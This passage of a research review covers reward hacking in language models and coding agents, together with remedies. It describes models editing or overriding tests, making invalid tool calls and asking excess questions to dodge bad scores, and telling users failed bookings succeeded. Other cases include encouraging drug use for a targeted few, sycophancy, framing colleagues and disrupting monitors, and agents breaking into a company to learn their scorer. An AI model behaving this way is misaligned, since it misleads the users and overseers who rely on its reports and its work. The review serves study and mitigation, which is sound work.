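- Rafailov and colleagues found the same kind of decline in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It could begin before the first pass through the data was complete.
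- Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less.
- Khalaf and colleagues showed that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among several outputs, including best-of-*n*.
- Another group tested reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. These did better on validation tests than models that only gave an answer, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when a policy trained against them.

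The last result matters when choosing a judge, because a judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may still be easier to exploit once a policy trains against it.

### Running out of honest improvements

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this movement also increases the true reward, at least at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, which may reduce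 the true reward.

Suppose a coding agent fixes the intended bug in a share *x* of its patches and silences error messages elsewhere in a share *y*. Silencing errors does harm, so the true reward is *x* − 0.5*y*. But the proxy rewards having fewer error messages, so it is *x* + 0.5*y*. If both shares start at zero and training follows the steepest increase in the proxy, *x* grows twice as fast as *y*. When every patch fixes its bug, *x* is 1, *y* is 0.5 and the true reward is 0.75. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by silencing errors in more patches. If it does so in every patch, the proxy rises from 1.25 to 1.5, but the true reward falls to 0.5.

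Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, with behaviour described by η, the list of action frequencies. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the size of the proxy reward, excluding any part that no policy can affect. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the right side is 0.89. The agent gains 1.12 per unit of change while it is learning to fix bugs, and 0.5 once it can gain only by silencing errors. The rule therefore stops training after the agent has learned to fix bugs and before it starts silencing errors.

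In experiments on small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases as agents optimised a proxy for it. The decline was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward, and less severe for agents with short horizons, which fits what MONA's designers saw in their grid game. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' stronger claim that the decline is a "structural guarantee" when a system optimises a compressed objective.

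The stopping rule prevented the decline every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might start to fall. If the developer's estimate of θ is too small, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the decline. For a coding agent, the list of action frequencies would be far too long to compute exactly, so a developer could only approximate the rule.

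### Rare but enormous errors

How much harm a bad proxy does can also depend on its largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. In this model, whether a KL penalty is enough to keep training useful depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

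Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for making programs faster, and the reward is the old running time divided by the new one. Real improvements might score between 1 and 5, but a patch that breaks the timer could score in the millions. Suppose also that the reward error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² under the reference policy, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million attempts. A policy that produces them in 1% of attempts raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the gain is the same and the divergence is about 0.00015. The agent can therefore earn this extra reward with a KL penalty arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than before.

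When the error is light-tailed, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of attempts requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of optimisation depends critically on the error's tail. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

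The heavy-tail theorem proves that there is a useless policy with a high reward and a tiny KL penalty, but training won't necessarily find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. The reassuring theorem assumes that error and utility are independent, which is probably false in practice. For example, when a patch silences error messages, the same lines of code can raise the proxy and lower the quality.

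Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed in two of the three tests, and the third was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model scored unusually highly. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These two models therefore seem to have no exploit that raises the average reward much for little KL divergence, but they are old and small, and later reward models may differ. The reward from a pass-or-fail test suite can't have a heavy tail because it never exceeds 1, but an agent can still game it by editing the tests.

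### A definition for imperfect proxies

Skalse and colleagues' definition makes almost every proxy hackable, so it is of little use for choosing between proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

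The paper's main example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left the cars on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

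$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ*J* is the new policy's gain over the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

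Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A high correlation before training is therefore reassuring only while the policy behaves much as it did then.

They tested the definition in five environments, including simulations of insulin treatment and a pandemic. Each proxy was correlated with the true reward at first, but unrestricted training lowered the true reward below the base policy's. One environment used Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a larger reward model supplies the true reward and a smaller one serves as the proxy, and the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

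The definition has been useful in later theory. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is not hackable. But the definition can exclude a lot of gaming. For example, when the agent starts with 10% repairs, 30% edited tests and 60% failures, the correlation between passing the tests and a real repair is about 0.41. If training ends with 12% repairs and 88% edited tests, the agent repairs more bugs than before, so this is not reward hacking under the definition. Most developers would call it reward hacking, particularly if they think a false pass is worse than a failure.

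### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues try to bring these ideas together in their proxy compression hypothesis. People want many things from an answer, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone. A judge has to compress these into a simple score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, an answer checker may give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument if both reach the same final answer.

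According to the hypothesis, reward hacking results from three forces. Compression leaves gaps in the score, and optimisation pushes the policy into them wherever a high score is easier to get there than by doing the work. The policy and the judge also adapt to each other during training, which can make the gaps more stable instead of closing them. Wang and colleagues then sort gaming into four levels, which they expect to appear in this order as systems become more capable:

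| Level | What the policy exploits | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to go with good work | Long explanations and many comments |
| Representation | Shortcuts that score the same as real work | Code that returns the expected answers only for the test inputs |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | Wording that persuades an AI reviewer to approve a bad patch |
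| Environment | The tests, logs and tools behind the score | Rewriting a test or turning off error logs |

The levels help a developer decide where to look for gaming, but much of the hypothesis restates older ideas. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable when it ranks policies differently from the true objective, and compression is one cause of such differences. Optimisation that pushes a policy into situations where the proxy fails is already known as extremal Goodhart.

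Two of the hypothesis's claims go further than the older models. It covers a judge that changes along with the policy, whereas the older models keep the proxy fixed. It also predicts that the judge and the policy will often end up with the same blind spots. Wolf and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with this prediction, because retraining the reward model became less useful with each round but did slow overoptimisation.

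The other new claim is that as systems become more capable, they shift from gaming surface features to gaming their environment. Gao and colleagues found similar curves for two policy sizes, but this doesn't test the claim because neither model could edit files. Access may matter more than capability, since a weak agent with write access to the test directory can delete a failing test, which a much stronger chatbot without tools can't do.

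Both claims would be easier to test if the hypothesis specified how to measure compression. Its formal statement defines compression as a mapping from many features to a score, but gives no measure of how much information is lost. One could still give the same agent several increasingly detailed reward signals and count how often it games each one. On the simplest reading of the hypothesis, more detail should mean less gaming. Process feedback is already a counterexample to that reading, because step scores contain more detail than a pass or a fail, but an agent can raise their total by adding harmless steps.

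## Gaming found in training runs and live products

Coding agents usually learn in simulated projects, which reproduce the computer well but not the person giving the instructions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' reactions to it in real sessions.

Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with it, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data is on-policy. Cursor says older data would make overoptimisation more likely.

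Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Both metrics also measure the kind of reaction that the training rewards, so they could improve even if the code did not.

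### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed, because those attempts never received a negative score. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and the agent gets a hard task right 20% of the time. Trying the task scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt effectively scores 0. Discarding invalid examples therefore acted as part of the reward, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. Cursor now counts invalid calls as negative examples.

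In the other failure, Composer began asking clarifying questions where an edit would have been risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

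A measure like the one in the A/B test could have missed the problem. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones stay in the code. If the agent attempts every request, 80 of its 100 edits stay. If it answers the risky requests with questions instead of edits, 72 of its 80 edits stay. The success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users end up with eight fewer edits that stay in the code.

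Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But gaming happens when the reward does not capture what users want, so they are assuming what they need to prove.

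Their two cases also support the claim only weakly. Cursor's own filter removed the broken calls before they could count against the model, and Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring, not complaints, revealed the excess questions. Cursor is also describing its own product and chose which failures to include. Real users provide information that a simulated grader lacks, but Composer usually gets their feedback within an hour of an edit, too early to reflect a bug that appears a month later.

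### Shortcuts in simulated projects

Cursor also trains Composer on simulated work. In one kind of task for Composer 2.5, an agent deletes a feature from a working project and the model has to rebuild it. The reward is based on the project's tests. Cursor found that the model sometimes recovered information about the missing code instead of working it out. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, reverse-engineered the file format and read a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. The tests could not reveal either shortcut because the rebuilt code passed. Cursor found them using AI monitoring agents.

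Wei and colleagues wiped each project's version history to prevent this kind of lookup, but a cache or compiled file can contain some of the same information. Cursor says the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved, which fits Wang and colleagues' prediction that more capable systems shift towards exploiting their environment. But Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, so the model had more chances to find such files.

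Agents can also target the grader during an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scorer worked.

Reports of gaming in training runs and live products don't show how far the reward has diverged from the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used small games where both are known. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of grid puzzles, into text that a language model can read. The agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward records how well it did what the designers wanted.

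In the game Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Stepping on and off a single arrow pays about as well:

| Model | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the game | Completes laps | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | Step back and forth | About 22 | About 0 |

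Someone who saw only the observed reward could hardly tell these two policies apart.

In another game, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The trained models learned to take the shortcut. Training with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps, led to the same behaviour as training with GRPO, because the models did not try the safe route. Prompting the models to explore only delayed this behaviour.

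In a third game, the agent has to reach a goal on an island and loses a point for every step. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game before they lost more points. This resembles Composer's broken tool calls. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal, and the step penalty then reinforced the mistake.

Their prompts did not state the goal of each game, which makes some of these results look more like ignorance than gaming. When they told the Qwen3-235B-Instruct model to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without being told. A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect.

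### Training for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user ratings seemed worth using as a reward because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the reward based on these ratings, together with several other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That was an early assessment, and because OpenAI made the changes together, it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

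Before the release, the automatic tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Those signals came from an A/B test based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test measured much the same thing as the new reward. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings in training, it will also earn more in the test.

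OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had the same problem, since customers rated it highly before they had seen the consequences.

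Meta measured the effects of training for approval in a live experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart emoji, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Hearts looked like a good proxy because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

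Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three, but weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

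The replies became more positive and bubbly. With too much optimisation, the model also repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a model can get more hearts by saying goodbye. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the version with the higher weight. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data did little to correct this, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward.

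Hearts increased after training, as the reward model predicted, but more hearts no longer meant more helpful replies. Meta could not have learned this from the reward model's 0.95 correlation with hearts, which measured only how well the model predicted them. Han and colleagues thought the middle version struck a healthy balance. Using that version limits the damage but does not make hearts a better measure of a good reply.

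### Treating some users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot that was trained on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

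In another setting, users asked the chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the others when it gave proper advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. A policy that can tell the two groups apart can earn higher ratings than one that treats everyone alike, because it can satisfy both.

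This kind of gaming is hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. The targeted chatbot also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking, which is harder to detect.

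The users in these experiments were all simulated, and their background descriptions suggested which of them were gullible or dependent. The targeting persisted when Williams and colleagues removed that cue. Later accounts from OpenAI and Meta confirm that real people's approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but the evidence that a model will learn to single out a small group comes from simulation.

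### How a rewarded habit spreads

A reward can change behaviour in situations where the trainers do not apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI found the increase while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to check for it too.

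The cause became clearer a few months later. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. For the same training tasks, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

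OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. Some of the model's answers also went into the examples for later fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the use of these words.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to counter it.

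Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* is a test environment that records separately whether a solution passes its tests and whether the mathematics is correct. A model learned to game the tests when 1% of its fine-tuning examples showed gaming. Reinforcement learning then made the gaming more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who trains a new coding agent on an old one's successful attempts could therefore teach it to cheat, since an attempt that passes by editing the tests also counts as a success.

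### From gaming to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on code also starts to misbehave in other ways. They told the model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the tricks worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, a result known as emergent misalignment.

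Outside researchers could not repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four public models and a public set of programming problems (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They added three ways to cheat on the problems, then tested the trained models for six kinds of misbehaviour, including disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague.

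When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models learned about the tricks only from documents, both Olmo models cheated and both GPT-OSS models did not. These are some of the resulting rates of misbehaviour:

| Model | Source of the tricks | Average of the six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
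| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

The highest average, 12.8%, comes mostly from the colleague test, and the other five tests average 2.4%. GPT-OSS 120B, which also learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, showed hardly any increase in misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the cheating was consistent but the wider misalignment was not.

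Some of the misbehaviour may also have had other causes. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved more after fine-tuning on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect in its model. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even in a comparison run where the tricks did not work, so cheating is less clearly the cause of its high misalignment scores. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested the model as it was just after cheating peaked, so the reported rates do not describe training as a whole.

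The reproduction therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Anthropic's result does. Wider misbehaviour can follow when a model learns to cheat, but how much depends on the model and on how it learned to cheat. The two studies used different models, training tasks and versions of the tests, so it is hard to explain why their results differ.

Standard tests may also miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even a model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The questions had nothing to do with code, but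 the answer format resembled the coding examples used in training.

Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also failed to remove these triggers. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, did not remove them either. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers had already found that a model's misbehaviour could depend on context after further training on human preferences.

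Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on examples that other models wrote, so the rates may differ for a coding agent that learns to cheat through reinforcement learning. In a few tests, Dubiński and colleagues used examples from the model they were training and found less context-dependent misbehaviour, though still some. A developer who finds that a coding agent has been editing tests should therefore also check it for other misbehaviour with prompts that resemble its coding tasks, even if it behaves well in ordinary conversation.

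## Ways to reduce gaming, and what tests of them show

A developer who catches a coding agent editing tests can change the score, change how training uses it, act on attempts that a detector flags, or change the instructions the model sees during training. Researchers have tested all four kinds of remedy, mostly on small models and with loopholes they chose themselves.

### Closing the loophole

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the trick. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented by Wong, Engels and Nanda at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares remedies on a typical case they built. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes solutions to programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks them. If the model defines its own function with that name, the model's version replaces the real one.

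*Steering RL Training*, the same team's write-up of this coding task, reports that before training the model gamed the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it gamed the tests on 79% of problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the function. When the team trained the model with the loophole closed, gaming stayed at about 0%.

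Closing a loophole works completely, but somebody has to know about it first, as the leftover cache in Cursor's training tasks showed.

Developers can also make honest attempts earn rewards more often. Most honest attempts at hard problems earn no reward, so training strongly favours a trick that always works. In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the same three researchers added easier problems, which raised the share the model could solve before training from 20% to 49%. The number of runs that ended in gaming fell from all ten with the hard set to six with the easier set, and gaming appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some gaming as well as delaying it.

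### Adding more judges

If two judges each miss a trick 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the trick gets past both 1% of the time. If they always miss the same tricks, that figure stays at 10%, the same as with one judge.

A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose three models give a padded patch scores of 9, 8 and 2. The average is 6.3, but the lowest is 2, so the patch gets a low reward. If all three models reward padding and give the patch 9, 8 and 8, the lowest score is still 8.

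*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share much of what it learned, so their disagreements reveal mistakes that come from a small sample of preferences, but not mistakes they all inherited from that model.

Larger language models have not removed this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, with other models' judgements as the reward. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but with long enough training the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as it had with one evaluator. Wong and colleagues found similarly that when a model learned to fool one AI judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by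 30% to 34%. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up.

Three language models that read the same patch are therefore probably less independent than they look. A test suite and a check on which files the agent changed use different evidence, so one trick is less likely to get past both.

### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Adding more judges does not help if the agent can alter the scores they send. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) addressed this by having the policy draw two actions independently at each step, one for the agent to perform and one, called the query, for the judge to score. The update changes only the probability of the query.

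Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to write a repair, which the judge scores at 1, or to alter the scoring program, which the judge scores at 0. Altering the program also adds 10 to any score recorded on that step. If the judge scores the action the agent performs, the repair gets 1 and altering the program gets 10. With decoupled approval, the agent alters the program on half of the steps regardless of the query, which adds 5 to each query's average. The repair averages 6 and altering the program averages 5, so the repair leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

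In general, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(\delta(s,k) + c\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where *k* is the query, δ is the judge's real score for it, and *c* is the amount that the performed action added. Like a baseline, *c* does not depend on *k*, so it leaves the average step unchanged.

The experiments used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, and the agent could push or throw the blocks.

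| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the performed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The largest drop in tampering came from approval alone. As with MONA, later rewards give the agent no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then lowered tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident.

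The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. That assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own score. For example, a patch may contain a comment that persuades an AI reviewer to approve it. The comment is part of the query, so it still raises the patch's score. The judge also has to score actions that nobody has carried out, which people may find harder. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true reward supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps.

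### Favouring broad peaks in the reward

Other remedies leave the score unchanged and limit how training changes the model. When repairing the code and editing the tests earn the same reward, a KL penalty keeps the odds between them close to what they were before training, so it helps most if the model rarely edited tests to begin with. But it also holds back useful learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty only to the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt, which is meant to preserve how the model represents the task while leaving its answers free to change. This method kept gaming below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. It is less clear why it works so well, since a model can represent a task correctly and still cheat at it.

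Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the KL penalty altogether. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool an AI judge by adding brackets and HTML tags to its answers. Extra brackets hardly change how good an answer is, so if they make the score jump, the judge is probably wrong. Ackermann and colleagues therefore steer training away from places where the score changes abruptly, by maximising

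$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

J is the expected proxy reward, and the second term is the squared length of its gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the parameters change. The number γ sets how heavily steepness is penalised. A narrow peak has steep sides, so the penalty favours broad ones. The algorithm calculates the gradient at the current parameters and again a small step away, then uses the difference to find which parameter changes would reduce the steepness. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the answers.

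They tested the method on instruction following and grade-school mathematics. In the mathematics runs below, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had access to the correct answer.

| Training | Instructions, 3-billion-parameter model: win rate | Mathematics, 0.5 billion: accuracy | Mathematics, 1.5 billion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
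| No regularisation | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger mathematics model lost almost all its mathematical ability as it learned to get high scores from the judge. The mathematics results are stronger evidence than the instruction results because they measure accuracy on the problems themselves. In the instruction task, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so a model that learned to match those preferences would score well in both training and evaluation.

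Gradient regularisation can also help when no single part of the reward is wrong. When a program checked the mathematics answers, the smaller model reached 56.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.1% with no regularisation and 44.2% with a KL penalty. Without regularisation, the model focused too much on the reward for formatting, which is easier to earn.

The theory assumes that similar answers have similar true quality, and that wrong scores form narrow peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a broad peak can also be wrong, in which case their method could make gaming worse. Test-editing may be an example, since an agent that deletes a failing test earns the full reward however it writes the rest of the patch.

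### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Gradient regularisation did much worse in a later test by Deng, Huang and colleagues, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and compared this run with one without gaming. In the run without gaming, the main direction in which the parameters had changed was much the same at step 80 as at step 20, with an average similarity of around 0.8 out of 1. In the gaming run, the average similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

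Their remedy, trusted-direction projection, begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. It finds the *K* directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix, and during reinforcement learning it keeps only the part of each gradient *G* that lies in those directions:

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

U holds the trusted directions, and Λ weights each one by its share of the change during clean training. If the only trusted direction is east, a gradient of 3 units east and 4 units north becomes 3 units east.

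These are the true rewards, measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Highest | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
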